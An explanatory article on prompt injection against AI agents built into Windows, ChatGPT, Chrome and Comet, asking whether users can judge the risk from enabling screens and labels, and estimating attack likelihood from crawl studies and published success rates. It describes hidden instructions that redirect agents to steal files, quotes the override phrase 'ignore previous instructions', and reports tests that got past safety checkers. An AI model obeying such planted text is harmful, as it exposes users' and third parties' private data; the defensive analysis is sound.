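# Can users judge the security risks of the AI features they are asked to enable?

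## What users are asked to switch on and what they are told

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, such as browsing the web, opening files or sending mail. Software companies have begun to build agents into products that people already use. Microsoft is adding them to Windows, and Google is adding them to its Chrome browser. OpenAI offers one in ChatGPT, and the search company Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, with an agent in its side panel.

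These agents work with the user's files, messages and logged-in accounts, and they share a security weakness that their makers acknowledge but have not been able to fix. In an attack called prompt injection, a stranger writes instructions into a web page, document or email, and an agent that reads them may follow them instead of the user's. Companies commonly leave users to decide whether the convenience is worth the risk, and put the relevant information in a settings menu, a pop-up or a help page.

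### How planted text redirects an agent

An ordinary chatbot only produces text, whereas an agent also acts for its user. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, gives the example of a user who can ask a browser's assistant to summarise a page's information about flights to London, or can tell an agent to book a flight there for next Friday. Chaikin and Sahib both work for Brave, a browser company that is developing its own agent.

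An agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and computes what text should follow. The developer connects the model to tools, which are ordinary software for tasks such as searching a mailbox, opening a web page or sending a message. When the model's output contains a request for a tool, the surrounding software runs the tool, adds the result to the text so far and passes it all back to the model. This cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer. The model therefore receives the company's standing instructions, the user's request and the contents of whatever the agent has opened as parts of one long text.

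Most software keeps commands and content apart. A conventional mail program can display the sentence "forward this to everyone" without acting on it, because it takes commands only from its buttons and menus. A language model doesn't separate them this way. Developers can mark which passages come from the user and which come from outside, and they can train the model to give the user's passages priority. Training makes the model very likely to do so but doesn't guarantee it. Parker (2025), of Google's browser security team, writes in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* that Google directs its Gemini model to prefer the user's instructions to anything on the page and trains it on known attacks. Parker nonetheless calls a model exposed to untrusted web content "inherently vulnerable" to injection. Some products have started with weaker protection. Chaikin and Sahib found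 that Comet passed the text of a web page to its model without separating it from the user's request.

In an invented example, a user asks an agent to summarise the day's unread mail, and the agent retrieves seven ordinary messages and one from a stranger that looks like a shop's newsletter. At the bottom, the newsletter contains an instruction in white text on a white background for any AI assistant that processes the message to find the latest bank statement and forward it to an address the stranger controls. All eight messages are now in the model's text beside the user's request. Often the model will summarise the newsletter and do nothing else. If the attack works, the model next outputs a request to search for the statement, and then a request to send it. The mail software carries out both because they come from an agent the user has authorised. The user then receives a summary of eight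 messages, which may or may not mention the forwarding.

The user in this example made none of the usual mistakes, such as clicking a bad link or opening an attachment. Without permission to send mail, the agent could not have forwarded the statement, though the planted line could still have distorted the summary. The permissions a user grants therefore largely determine how much the user can lose.

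Attackers can plant such text in many places. Parker lists malicious sites, third-party content embedded in otherwise legitimate pages, and material from other users, such as product reviews. Anthropic, which makes the browser agent Claude for Chrome, has also tested attacks placed in a page's address or the title of a browser tab. Parker calls the technique "indirect prompt injection" and Microsoft calls it "cross-prompt injection", so a user who sees both terms cannot easily tell that they mean the same thing.

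### The Windows switch

Companies put the decision to users in two forms. An enabling screen is the one-time notice or switch through which a user turns on an AI feature. A permission prompt is a request to approve a single action while the agent is working. At an enabling screen, users have to judge a whole class of future tasks, most of which they have not thought of yet. A permission prompt concerns something concrete, such as a purchase or a message, but it interrupts a task that the user wanted to hand over.

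Microsoft's "Experimental agentic features" setting in Windows 11 comes with an unusually frank warning. Microsoft began releasing the setting in November 2025 to Windows Insiders, volunteers who test unfinished versions of Windows, and describes it on a support page, *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025). Turning it on lets Windows create separate accounts for agents and an "agent workspace", a contained desktop where an agent can click, type and scroll while the user keeps working. Copilot Actions, a Microsoft assistant that operates apps and files on the user's behalf, runs in this workspace.

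The setting is off by default, which Windows Central's *Microsoft has issued an urgent warning to Windows 11 users* attributed to the danger of injection. On the support page, Microsoft warns that malicious content in a document or in an app's visible elements can override an agent's instructions. The result could be "data exfiltration or malware installation", meaning the agent may send the user's data to an outsider or install harmful software.

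Microsoft has since softened the advice that goes with this warning, though its description of the threat is unchanged. In November 2025, Windows Central quoted the support page as advising users to "only enable this feature if you understand the security implications". SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Highlights Security Risks Introduced by New Agentic AI Feature* reported the same condition. In the version of the page updated on December 5, 2025, Microsoft instead recommends that users "read through this information and understand the security implications". Under the November wording, users who did not understand the implications were to leave the setting off. The December version does not say what they should do if they still don't understand after reading. In both versions, users have to judge their own understanding, and the page gives them nothing to check it against.

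Users see much less than this when they turn the features on. According to Windows Report's *Microsoft Confirms Windows 11 Agentic Features Comes With Security Risks*, selecting the setting opens a confirmation pop-up saying that the features are still being tested and "may impact the performance or security of your ...". A Windows 11 Forum tutorial, *Enable or Disable Experimental Agentic Features in Windows 11*, gives the same wording. The warning does not mention planted instructions, stolen files or malware. It also groups together two very different outcomes. Users will notice a slower laptop and can reverse the change, but they won't notice a stranger copying their tax return and can't undo it.

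A further difficulty is that users cannot get the protection the switch offers without accepting at least some new exposure. Microsoft describes it as a security feature with no AI capabilities of its own, with some justification, because an agent with its own account and workspace is easier to contain and audit than one running under the user's account. But the switch also makes it possible for agents to reach the user's files. Apps such as Copilot can request and get access to read and change files in six folders in the user's profile (Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos). For many people, these folders hold nearly everything of value on the computer.

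Only an administrator can turn the setting on, and it then applies to all users of the device, including other administrators. On a family computer, a parent who confirms the pop-up also turns the setting on for their partner and any children with accounts. Agent accounts can also access other people's files in any folder open to all signed-in users, such as the public folders that households and small offices use to share files.

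In the first preview, the only way to keep agents out of the six folders was to turn the whole setting off. In newer preview versions, each agent has its own settings page with three options for the folders: always allow, ask every time, or never allow. By default, Windows asks for consent when an agent requests the files. As Microsoft describes them, the options apply to the six folders as a set, so a user who wants help with a music collection must also decide about Documents. Windows also asks before an agent runs a "connector", software that links it to an app or a system tool. Users now make several narrower decisions instead of one broad one, so a single wrong answer can expose less, but they have more questions to answer.

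The number of switches has kept growing. In October 2026 another Windows 11 Forum tutorial, *Enable or Disable Copilot Cowork to Automatically Take Actions in Copilot app*, explained a setting that lets Copilot Cowork, a Microsoft agent for office work, act without waiting for approval. The setting can apply to one account or to all users of the computer. In a blog post that month, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, which the same forum reprinted, Microsoft acknowledged that customers may feel they have only two options, one of which is to give agents unrestricted access and hope.

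### OpenAI's labels and the case for leaving the choice to users

OpenAI chose a short label that it could attach to many settings, whereas Microsoft wrote a long warning for one. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced that a list of existing features would be labeled "Elevated Risk" wherever they appear in ChatGPT, its browser ChatGPT Atlas and its coding assistant Codex. The announcement defines prompt injection as an attempt by a third party to mislead an AI system into following malicious instructions or revealing sensitive information.

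OpenAI illustrates the label with Codex, which a programmer can give internet access so that it can, for instance, look up documentation. The settings screen shows the label next to an explanation of what changes, what risks may follow and when the access is appropriate. Instead of allowing full access, the programmer can use the same screen to restrict Codex to a list of approved web domains and limit the types of request it may send to them. Someone who understands these controls can keep most of the benefit while closing many of the routes by which data could leave. But the controls are for programmers, and choosing sensible domains or request types takes knowledge that most ChatGPT users do not have.

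The company concedes that the AI industry's safeguards do not yet fully address some of the risks of network access. It justifies offering the features anyway by arguing that "some users may be comfortable taking on these risks" and that users should be able to decide whether and how to use the features, particularly when they work with private data.

This argument has considerable merit, because two people with the same agent can have very different things at stake. One may use it to compare vacuum cleaner prices in a browser with no logged-in accounts, while another connects a mailbox full of clients' medical correspondence. OpenAI cannot easily tell how much a leak would hurt each of them, and a rule strict enough for the second would take a useful tool away from the first. The argument's weakness is that users know what they stand to lose, but the company knows which attacks it has tried,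 how often they succeeded and what its safeguards caught. A sound decision needs both kinds of knowledge, and users learn very little of what the company knows from a two-word label.

"Elevated" implies a comparison, but OpenAI does not state the baseline. Users might take it to be ChatGPT without internet access, ordinary web browsing, or the same feature a year earlier. The company plans to remove each label once it determines that advances in security have sufficiently reduced the risk for general use, but it does not publish the threshold for that decision. The label therefore shows only whether OpenAI considers the risk elevated, and users have no figures with which to dispute that judgement. The closest the announcement comes to giving a likelihood is an aside that OpenAI considers Lockdown Mode, a stricter optional setting, unnecessary for most people.

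### Browser agents from Google and Perplexity

It is less clear when users choose to enable Google's browser agent. In January 2026 the company announced "auto browse", which lets Gemini scroll, click and type in Chrome. 9to5Google (2026) reported at the launch that a user starts it by typing a task into the Gemini panel. Chrome's settings also have a switch called "Let Gemini browse for you". Google's *Use Gemini in Chrome* lists this switch with the permissions for precise location, the microphone and sharing the current tab. The permissions look alike in such a list, but letting Gemini act on websites where the user is signed in exposes them to far more risk than sharing their precise location.

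According to Google's help page *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, Gemini presents a plan after the user describes a task, and the user checks it and clicks "Start Task". Google asks the user to confirm that Gemini has correctly understood the request, the page and any personal information, and cautions that Gemini will choose which sites to visit and may share personal details with them. This check can catch a misunderstanding, but it offers little protection against prompt injection, because the agent reads most of the text that could redirect it only after the user has approved the plan.

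Permission prompts fill part of that gap. Google intends Gemini to ask before it sends a communication, submits a web form, changes the user's data or opens a site with highly sensitive financial or health information. For some steps, such as completing a payment or accepting terms of service, Gemini may hand the task back to the user. When someone first uses Gemini Spark, another Google agent that can work through Chrome, Chrome asks for permission to connect the two. Spark then asks for confirmation before every task that involves browsing. These confirmations can become numerous, since Google allows AI Pro subscribers up to 20 multi-step tasks a day and AI Ultra subscribers up to 200.

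This help page describes the threat more fully than any other material for ordinary users considered here. Google explains that a website, an email or a document may contain instructions that the agent can see but the user cannot. It warns that an agent might, for example, post private information from the user's emails on a public website, or send the user's Gmail messages to an outside service without the user knowing. Google adds that its safeguards do not guarantee protection against every risk and that watching the agent is the user's most important defence. It also tells users, "You're responsible for Gemini's actions during a task". However, a user can go from typing a task to clicking "Start Task" without opening the help page.

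At the start of a task, Perplexity's Comet asks users whether it may act for them. The Hans India's *Perplexity’s Comet Assistant Gets Major Upgrade With More Transparency, Control and Safety* describes three options: users can do the task themselves, let Comet act once, or grant it ongoing permission. Comet asks again before it logs in to an account or makes a purchase. TechRadar's *Perplexity upgrades Comet to multitask across your tabs* adds that the initial request appears when Comet could work better by clicking links, filling in forms or extracting data from a page, and that the answer applies for the rest of the task. Neither article mentions a security warning in the request. Both present the request as a way for users to control how much the assistant does on its own.

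The option of ongoing permission blurs the line between permission prompts and enabling screens. It appears in a prompt during one task, but a user who chooses it has in effect enabled the same action for later tasks. Perplexity explains the option more clearly to organisations. In the help article *Managing Comet Assistant permissions*, available in an unofficial copy, Morales tells administrators that "Always Allow" lets Comet act without asking the user to confirm. Administrators can remove that option for their staff. They can also choose whether Comet may control a particular website, only read it, or not open it at all. The article mentions prompt injection once, as something that Perplexity's layered design mitigates, and does not explain what it is.

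Digital Watch's *Comet browser update puts privacy in users’ hands* describes a panel on Comet's homepage where individual users can later turn the assistant's permissions on or off. Cubbins (2026), in *Perplexity just gave paying Comet subscribers another huge reason to abandon the browser*, reported that browser control has required "Computer" credits since September 2026, which annoyed people who already pay for a subscription. Users can weigh the cost in credits, but they have no such figure for the security risk.

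### The notices compared

The table lists the information that each notice or request gives the user. Everyone who turns on the Windows setting sees the pop-up, but only users who look for the support and help pages see those.

| Notice | Threat | Likelihood | Severity | What the user can do | Who else is affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows pop-up, as Windows Report quotes it | An effect on "security", with no attack named | "May" | Not given | Go ahead or leave the setting off | Not given |
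| Support page from Microsoft | Cross-prompt injection, with a short explanation | Not given | Data theft, malware | Leave the setting off; in newer versions, set folder access for each agent | All users of the device |
| "Elevated Risk" label and announcement from OpenAI | Prompt injection in the announcement; only "risk" in the label | "Elevated", with no baseline | Loss of sensitive information | Leave the feature off; in Codex, limit domains and request types | Not given |
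| Auto browse help page from Google | Prompt injection, with examples | Not given; no guarantee of protection | Private data made public, mail sent to outsiders | Check the plan, watch the task, stop it, turn the feature off | Not given |
| Comet's request, as The Hans India and TechRadar describe it | Not given | Not given | Not given | Do the task oneself, allow once, allow from now on | Not given |

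The likelihood column contains the least information. "May" could mean a one-in-ten chance or a one-in-a-million chance, and "elevated" is hardly more definite. Companies do have some relevant numbers. Anthropic has published attack success rates for Claude for Chrome, meaning the share of test attacks that made the agent do what the attacker wanted. On four browser-specific attack types, new safeguards reduced the rate from 35.7% to 0%. These rates help assess the safeguards, but they don't measure a user's chance of being harmed. To estimate that, the user would also need to know how often attacks appear in their own mail and browsing, and Anthropic cautions that internal tests cannot reproduce the full complexity of how people use the web.

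The last column shows that only Microsoft tells the user that the decision affects other people, and it mentions only other users of the computer. A mailbox also holds messages from friends, colleagues and clients, and a successful attack exposes them too. These people never saw the screen for enabling the feature, and it didn't remind the user about them.

### What a user needs in order to judge the risk

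Microsoft asks users to understand the "security implications", and OpenAI says its labels help users make "informed choices about risk". Both phrases leave the standard undefined. A workable definition is that users can judge the risk of an AI feature if they understand what can go wrong, roughly how likely it is, how bad it would be, and what they would lose by refusing the feature.

The four belong together because users need all of them to weigh a feature's value against its risk. Let *B* be the value of the feature to the user over a year, *p* the chance of a successful attack in that year, and *L* the loss if one occurs. On a simple reckoning, the feature is worth having when *B* is greater than *p* × *L*. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent saves someone time worth £200 a year, and that the theft of their documents would cost them £20,000 in money and trouble. They should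 accept if the yearly chance of such a theft is below 1 in 100. The test requires only a rough idea of the chance, because being able to tell 1 in 10 from 1 in 10,000 is enough to decide. Someone who cannot do even that cannot make the comparison, however well they understand the rest.

Users first need to know what can go wrong, because they can't estimate the chance of an event they haven't imagined. A person who thinks of the danger as a virus may feel safe because they have antivirus software, and one who thinks of it as the AI making an error may expect to spot the error and correct it. Notices tend to include little about what users lose by refusing. One user may have to spend an hour each week filling in tedious forms, while another, whose disability makes a mouse and keyboard hard to use, may lose access to much of the web. Some products also allow partial refusal. A user can keep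 an agent out of the six Windows folders, or let Comet act only once, and so give up only part of the benefit.

It is fair to test whether users can judge a feature's risks when the company leaves that judgement to them. Companies do this when they ask for the user's own understanding on the enabling screen, or state on a help page that the user is responsible for what the agent does. Restaurant customers, by contrast, can reasonably eat without estimating the chance of food poisoning, because inspectors visit the kitchen and the owner answers for the food. Users do not need technical knowledge of language models to pass the test, just as drivers do not need to know how brakes work to judge an icy road. A user who meets all four conditions may still reasonably switch the feature on.

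## Why the chance of an attack is hard to estimate

None of the notices compared above gives users a value for *p*, the chance of a successful attack in a year. Researchers and companies have published figures for some of the factors that determine *p*, but combining them gives estimates from less than one in a million to far above 50%, depending on who the user is and which test result is used.

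### A formula for the yearly risk

Suppose an agent reads one item, such as a web page or an email. The item harms the user only if it contains an injection, the agent follows the injection, and following it does damage. Let *a* be the chance that the item contains an injection (the exposure), *s* the chance that the agent follows it (the attack success rate), and *h* the chance that harm results once it does. The chance of harm from that one item is *a* × *s* × *h*, so the chance of no harm is 1 − *a* × *s* × *h*. An agent that reads *n* items in a year gets through all of them unharmed with a chance of (1 − *a* × *s* × *h*)ⁿ. The yearly risk is whatever remains:

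*p* = 1 − (1 − *a* × *s* × *h*)ⁿ

When the result is small, it is very close to *n* × *a* × *s* × *h*, so an error in any factor changes it proportionally. Someone who overestimates the exposure a hundredfold, for example, will overestimate the risk a hundredfold too. The formula also assumes that the items are independent of each other, which is roughly right for unrelated web pages and wrong for a series of emails from one attacker.

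Users know most about *h*, because it depends largely on what they have let the agent access. But *h* also depends on what the attacker wants. Even an agent with access to everything does no damage if the planted instruction only asks it to write a poem. Published tests are little help here, because testers usually choose scenarios in which a successful attack would do serious harm.

Users who count only their own browsing may greatly underestimate the number of items, *n*, even though it seems the easiest factor to know. An agent that reads 20 pages a day reads 7,300 in a year. It chooses many of those pages itself, and a single request to compare hotels may lead it to open several dozen.

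### Injections found on the public web

The best available figure for exposure comes from a search of a web archive. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website) for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as "ignore previous instructions" and its many variants. These addresses made up about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages that a program gathers by following links.

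A news article about prompt injection will contain the same phrases as a real injection, so the researchers sorted the 27,860 matches into groups and checked them by hand, keeping those that worked as instructions to an AI. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about 8 pages in every million. At that rate, an agent reading 7,300 randomly chosen pages a year would meet a page with an injection about once every 17 years.

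Most of these injections did not target the user. Khodayari and colleagues studied the aims of 15,387 injections, including cases they added from two search engines for internet-connected machines. More than half were meant to disrupt any AI that read them, and the most common wording was an instruction to return random numbers. Around 4,100 were meant to protect content, for instance by forbidding an AI to train on a page or reuse someone's personal details. About 3,100 were traps for bots, such as an instruction to any AI filling in a form to include a particular word. About 1,500 were meant to improve a reputation, often by demanding a favourable review or a citation.

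Only 13 of the 15,387 sought to extract data. Nine of those asked for the AI's standing instructions, which are the developer's secret, not the user's, and four asked for other secrets. Another 157 contained destructive commands, such as one that deletes every file on a computer. Those would matter where an agent can run commands, but few people have given an agent that power over a machine they care about.

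Two company reports suggest that the threat is changing, although neither estimates how common injections are. According to Khodayari and colleagues, Google's researchers also searched Common Crawl and found that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. If that pace continued for a year, the number would triple. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described injections in its own monitoring data that disguise their wording or assemble it only when the page loads. A search for fixed phrases would tend to miss these.

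### Why a crawl does not measure a user's exposure

The figure of eight pages per million describes the Common Crawl archive. Users can't work out their own exposure from it, because nobody's agent reads pages the way Common Crawl collects them.

The injections are concentrated on a few sites. All 9,676 pages were on just 285 hosts, and one template, which asks for a story on a given topic, accounted for 1,463 pages on two hosts. An agent sent to search one of those two hosts could encounter several of these pages in a morning, while a user who never visits either would encounter none. Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates on the 10,000 most popular sites and much higher rates on sites ranked between 100,000th and one millionth. Rates were raised even on some popular sites for job listings and shopping, and both are natural tasks to give an agent.

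The count partly overstates the danger, because about half of all the injections were in HTTP headers, technical information that a server sends with a page and a browser never displays. An agent that works from screenshots or visible text never receives them. But the search missed injections in images and most of those in languages other than English. A site can also show a harmless version of a page to a crawler and a malicious one to an AI agent, and the archive would then hold only the harmless one. Because of these omissions, the researchers call their result a lower bound.

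The largest gap is that a public crawl contains no private mail, shared documents, chat messages or calendar invitations, and little from behind a login. These places hold the most for a hijacked agent to steal, and an attacker with only an email address can reach a chosen person there without waiting for that person's agent to visit a particular page. The study does not show whether the rate of injections in an ordinary inbox is above or below 8 per million, and the rate could easily differ between an accountant and a retired teacher.

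A search for known phrases is also biased toward the injections that matter least. Someone who wants to annoy scrapers has no reason to avoid an obvious phrase like "ignore all previous instructions", but a thief who has tested an attack against a real product would drop a phrase that every filter looks for. This may partly explain why only 13 of the injections found sought data.

### How the success rate depends on the test

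Companies have published far more about *s* than about *a*, but an attack success rate depends on the model, the task, the attacker's skill, the number of tries and the safeguards in place. Accurate figures for the same model can therefore make it look either safe or unsafe, as they do for Claude Opus 4.6, an early 2026 model that Anthropic has since superseded several times. VentureBeat reported from Anthropic's figures that attacks in a constrained coding environment failed on all 200 attempts, even without safeguards. When the model used a graphical interface, looking at a screen and clicking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

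Readers also have to check whether a percentage is a rate per attempt or per scenario. A rate per attempt is the share of all tries that succeed. A rate per scenario is the share of test situations in which at least one try succeeds, so it rises as the attacker gets more tries. In one test of screen control, attackers succeeded in 5 of 2,800 attempts (0.18%) against Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026. All five successes came in one of the 14 scenarios, so the rate per scenario was 7%.

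Both kinds of rate appear in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on the models' abilities and risks published on September 1. In the coding and screen-control tests, Anthropic used Shade, an automated attacker built by the security company Gray Swan. Shade improves its attacks by trial and error on the test scenarios, so it approximates an adaptive attacker, who changes the attack after seeing what fails. In the browser test, Anthropic reused attacks that had worked against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7.

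The table shows results for two models, both allowed to reason before answering. In the browser test, "safeguards" means auto mode, in which a second program checks each risky action before the agent carries it out. In the other tests, it means probes, which scan incoming material for text that looks like an injection.

| Test | Model | Attempts that succeeded, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, no safeguards | Attempts that succeeded, safeguards on | Scenarios broken, safeguards on |
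|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, original Shade, 200 attempts per scenario | Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| | Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger Shade, 200 attempts per scenario | Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| | Opus 5 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| Screen control, Shade, 200 attempts per scenario | Fable 5.1 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
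| | Opus 5 | 0.18% | 1 of 14 | 0.18% | 1 of 14 |
| Browser, reused attacks, 10 attempts per scenario | Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |
| | Opus 5 | 2.09% | 7 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |

Without safeguards, attack success rates for Fable 5.1 range from 0.07% to 56.87%, a difference of about 800 times. Safeguards help a great deal in coding and the browser, but make no difference to the few screen-control attacks that worked. The table doesn't support a general rule about which tasks are safest, because coding was the safe setting for Opus 4.6 but is the dangerous one for Fable 5.1. On a separate benchmark that Gray Swan ran, however, Fable 5.1 was most vulnerable in screen control, where attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 4.1% of the time, compared with 0.3% in coding.

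Anthropic describes the Shade tests as deliberately generous to the attacker, who trains on the test's own scenarios and gets 200 tries at each. Real attackers usually don't know how their target has set up the agent, and repeated tries may expose them. The coding rates are therefore a better measure of how the defences hold up under strong attack than of how likely a real attack is to succeed. The browser rates may understate the risk, because the attacks were written for an older model and never adjusted, which makes them easier to resist than those of a persistent human.

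Khodayari and colleagues tested 13 models on 100 injections that people had actually planted in web pages. They asked each model to summarise the pages, which they supplied in four formats. Commercial models whose makers keep the details private followed the planted text in 5 of 800 runs, or 0.6%. Small open models followed it 8% of the time when given the pages as plain text, without layout or formatting. These rates measure only whether the summary changed, and an agent that follows an injection when writing a summary might still refuse to send a stranger the user's files.

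### Comparisons between companies

The risk of a successful attack can depend as much on the product as on the task. Gray Swan worked with the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and several AI developers to build a benchmark from 1,804 attacks submitted to public competitions. Given 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in 1.0% of cases. The lowest success rate against another company's model was 9.2%, for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, and most of the others fell between 24% and 53%. Anthropic published the comparison, and notes that the other companies' models may or may not have had extra safeguards when Gray Swan tested them.

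Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the company's coding agent, Claude Code, with OpenAI's Codex. Anthropic commissioned the test from an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, which kept the scenarios secret from it. Each of the 72 scenarios was run ten times, and a successful attack would have led to irreversible harm such as fraud or the theft of sensitive data. With auto mode on, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, with OpenAI's comparable Auto-review setting on, 42 of 720 attempts succeeded (5.83%). With that setting off and Codex in its Full Access mode, the success rate was 19.03%. The Claude models without safeguards averaged 0.09%.

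The gap is too wide to be chance, but several details limit what a buyer can conclude from it. Trajectory Labs connected both agents to the browser through the same plain software, without the protections that each company builds into its own browser extension. It had developed the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7. The attacks were new to every model in the comparison, but Anthropic had had time to learn from Opus 4.7's weaknesses when it trained that model's successors. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review before Anthropic published the results. The figures are per attempt, so they indicate how a single planted page would probably fare, but not how long an agent would resist an attacker who kept trying.

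### A worked example

The formula shows how these differences affect one user's risk. Suppose a user's agent reads 7,300 web pages a year, with an exposure of 8 injections per million pages. The success rate is one of two measured values, either the 0.6% of real injections that commercial models followed when summarising, or the 17.8% rate at which a single attempt beat Opus 4.6 at screen control. At first, *h* is assumed to be 1, meaning that every injection the agent follows does harm.

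The expected number of injections in the year is 7,300 × 0.000008, or 0.058. Multiplying by 0.6% gives a yearly risk of about 1 in 2,900, and multiplying by 17.8% gives about 1 in 97. But most injections on the web do no such harm. Only 13 in 15,387 are designed to obtain data, and counting only those makes both risks nearly 1,200 times smaller.

If an attacker sends the same user ten emails, each containing an injection that the agent will read and that would be harmful if followed, exposure rises from 8 in a million to 100%. The yearly risk is then 1 − (1 − 0.006)¹⁰, or 5.8%, at the lower success rate and 1 − (1 − 0.178)¹⁰, or 86%, at the higher one.

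| Case | Success rate 0.6% | Success rate 17.8% |
|---|---|---|
| 7,300 web pages, every injection harmful | 1 in 2,900 | 1 in 97 |
| 7,300 web pages, only injections seeking data harmful | 1 in 3.4 million | 1 in 114,000 |
| Ten targeted emails | 1 in 17 | 6 in 7 |

The last figure, 86%, is probably too high. If every attempt on Opus 4.6 had an independent 17.8% chance of success, 20 attempts would have broken it about 98% of the time, yet the success rate after 200 attempts was only 78.6%. Evidently, attacks almost always failed in some situations and succeeded quickly in others. Ten emails to one person resemble ten tries at a single situation, so the risk lies between 17.8%, if they all succeed or fail together, and 86%, if they are independent.

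In the previous section's invented case, the user should have accepted any risk below 1 in 100. On the open web, three of the four estimates put the risk well below that limit, and the other puts it at the limit. If an attacker sends the same user ten emails, the user should refuse the feature under either success rate. The user's data, habits and software are the same in both cases. The difference is whether an attacker has decided to email them, which they cannot look up.

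### What a perfect score can rule out

Tests in which no attack succeeded put an upper limit on the success rate, but they don't show that the feature is safe. A statistical shortcut called the rule of three approximates that limit. If the true success rate is *q*, the chance of seeing no successes in *N* independent tests is (1 − *q*)ᴺ, which falls to 5% when *q* is about 3/*N*. After *N* tests without a success, one can therefore rule out rates above roughly 3/*N* with 95% confidence, but not lower rates.

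Although no attack on auto mode succeeded in 110 browser scenarios, the true success rate could therefore be as high as 2.7% per scenario. In the Trajectory Labs test, the upper bound depends on what counts as a separate trial. If all 720 attempts on a model were independent, the true rate could be as high as 0.42% per attempt. If the ten runs of each scenario always had the same result, there were effectively only 72 trials, and the rate could be as high as 4.2%.

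For a user who gets ten targeted emails, the two readings happen to give the same risk of about 4%, whether the ten attempts are independent at 0.42% each or all succeed or fail together at 4.2%. A test with no failures is therefore compatible with a risk of 1 in 24 for that user, when the threshold in the example was 1 in 100. To lower the bound to 1 in 100, a tester would need about 300 different scenarios with no failures.

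Even then, the rule applies only to the kinds of attack the testers tried. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, took records of real coding sessions and inserted harmful actions designed to get past auto mode's checking program. The program missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. These figures don't include the model's own resistance, and Anthropic warns against applying them to ordinary use. They do show that a defence that stops every attack in one set can still miss a measurable share of others when testers look for weaknesses.

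### Why experts cannot settle on a figure either

Even a specialist with access to all the tests would have trouble working out a dependable rate to give users, because attackers study their targets and change tactics. Insurers can use last year's car accident claims to price next year's policies because hazards such as icy roads do not adapt to drivers.

An estimate of how often attacks succeed can go out of date because attackers improve, and so do the people who imitate them. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported that resistance to prompt injection had improved more than anything else in the company's agent safety tests. In coding, 2.68% of attempts by the original version of Shade, Gray Swan's simulated attacker, succeeded against the model. Gray Swan then trained Shade for longer on more varied attacks, and by September the rate for the same model in the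 same 40 scenarios was 90.93%. Opus 5 had looked safer than Fable 5.1 against the original Shade, but it looked more vulnerable against the stronger version. An expert who had recommended Opus 5 for its coding security would have had to withdraw the advice within weeks, although the model had not changed.

Published attack success rates for Claude Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, range from 0.41% to 86.87%. When the model came out in June, Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency that reviewed its system card, cited a rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks in coding, with 200 attempts per scenario. In September, Anthropic reported 9.70% for the original Shade attacker and 86.87% for the stronger one. The 0.41% and 9.70% figures may come from different set-ups. Between June and September, Anthropic also began to include cases where a filter for dangerous requests passes the work to an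 older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which supplied 99% of Fable 5's valid responses in the September test.

Because of this handover, someone who selects Fable 5.1 may have part of a task done by Opus 4.8 or Opus 5, so their risk also depends on how secure those models are. In the coding tests, every successful attack on Fable 5.1 went through a fallback model, and none succeeded in the few thousand requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. In the browser test without safeguards, 21 of the 29 successful attacks involved a fallback model.

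Mistakes in published results add to the uncertainty. Gray Swan discovered that some runs in earlier system cards were labeled "without thinking" even though the models had reasoned before answering. Reasoning can change the attack success rate considerably. In the corrected screen-control test, 0.18% of attempts succeeded against Opus 5 with reasoning and 3.57% without. Anthropic disclosed and fixed the error, but anyone who had relied on the earlier figures had been comparing mislabeled results.

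Models also change faster than anyone can study them. Fable 5 appeared on June 9, Opus 5 on July 24 and Fable 5.1 on September 1. Anthropic announced the next version on November 9 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). That is four releases in five months from one developer, so a user who gave consent in June may have been relying on a different model by autumn without making a new decision. Updates will often make the agent safer, but they also mean that a careful estimate of *s* describes a product its maker will soon replace.

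An average risk is also hard to interpret when all users share the same weakness. Burglars have to break into houses one at a time, so the number of burglaries in a town varies only modestly from year to year. But millions of people may use the same model, and an email that takes over one person's agent will probably take over many others. Anthropic gives the example of an email sent to a thousand inboxes, which could compromise every agent that summarises it. Such a risk may produce almost no losses for several years and then a great many in one week, so past losses would be a poor guide to it. A figure of 1 in 10,000 per year could mean a steady number of victims each year or a one-in-a-thousand chance that a tenth of all users are attacked together. A company would need different precautions in each case, even if each user's odds are the same.

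### The case for ignoring the risk

Someone could accept that the chance of an attack is hard to estimate and still conclude that most people need not worry. Most users would make the same decision whether the chance was 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 3 million. People cross roads and use credit cards without knowing the exact risks, and there is fairly good evidence that untargeted attacks rarely hurt ordinary users.

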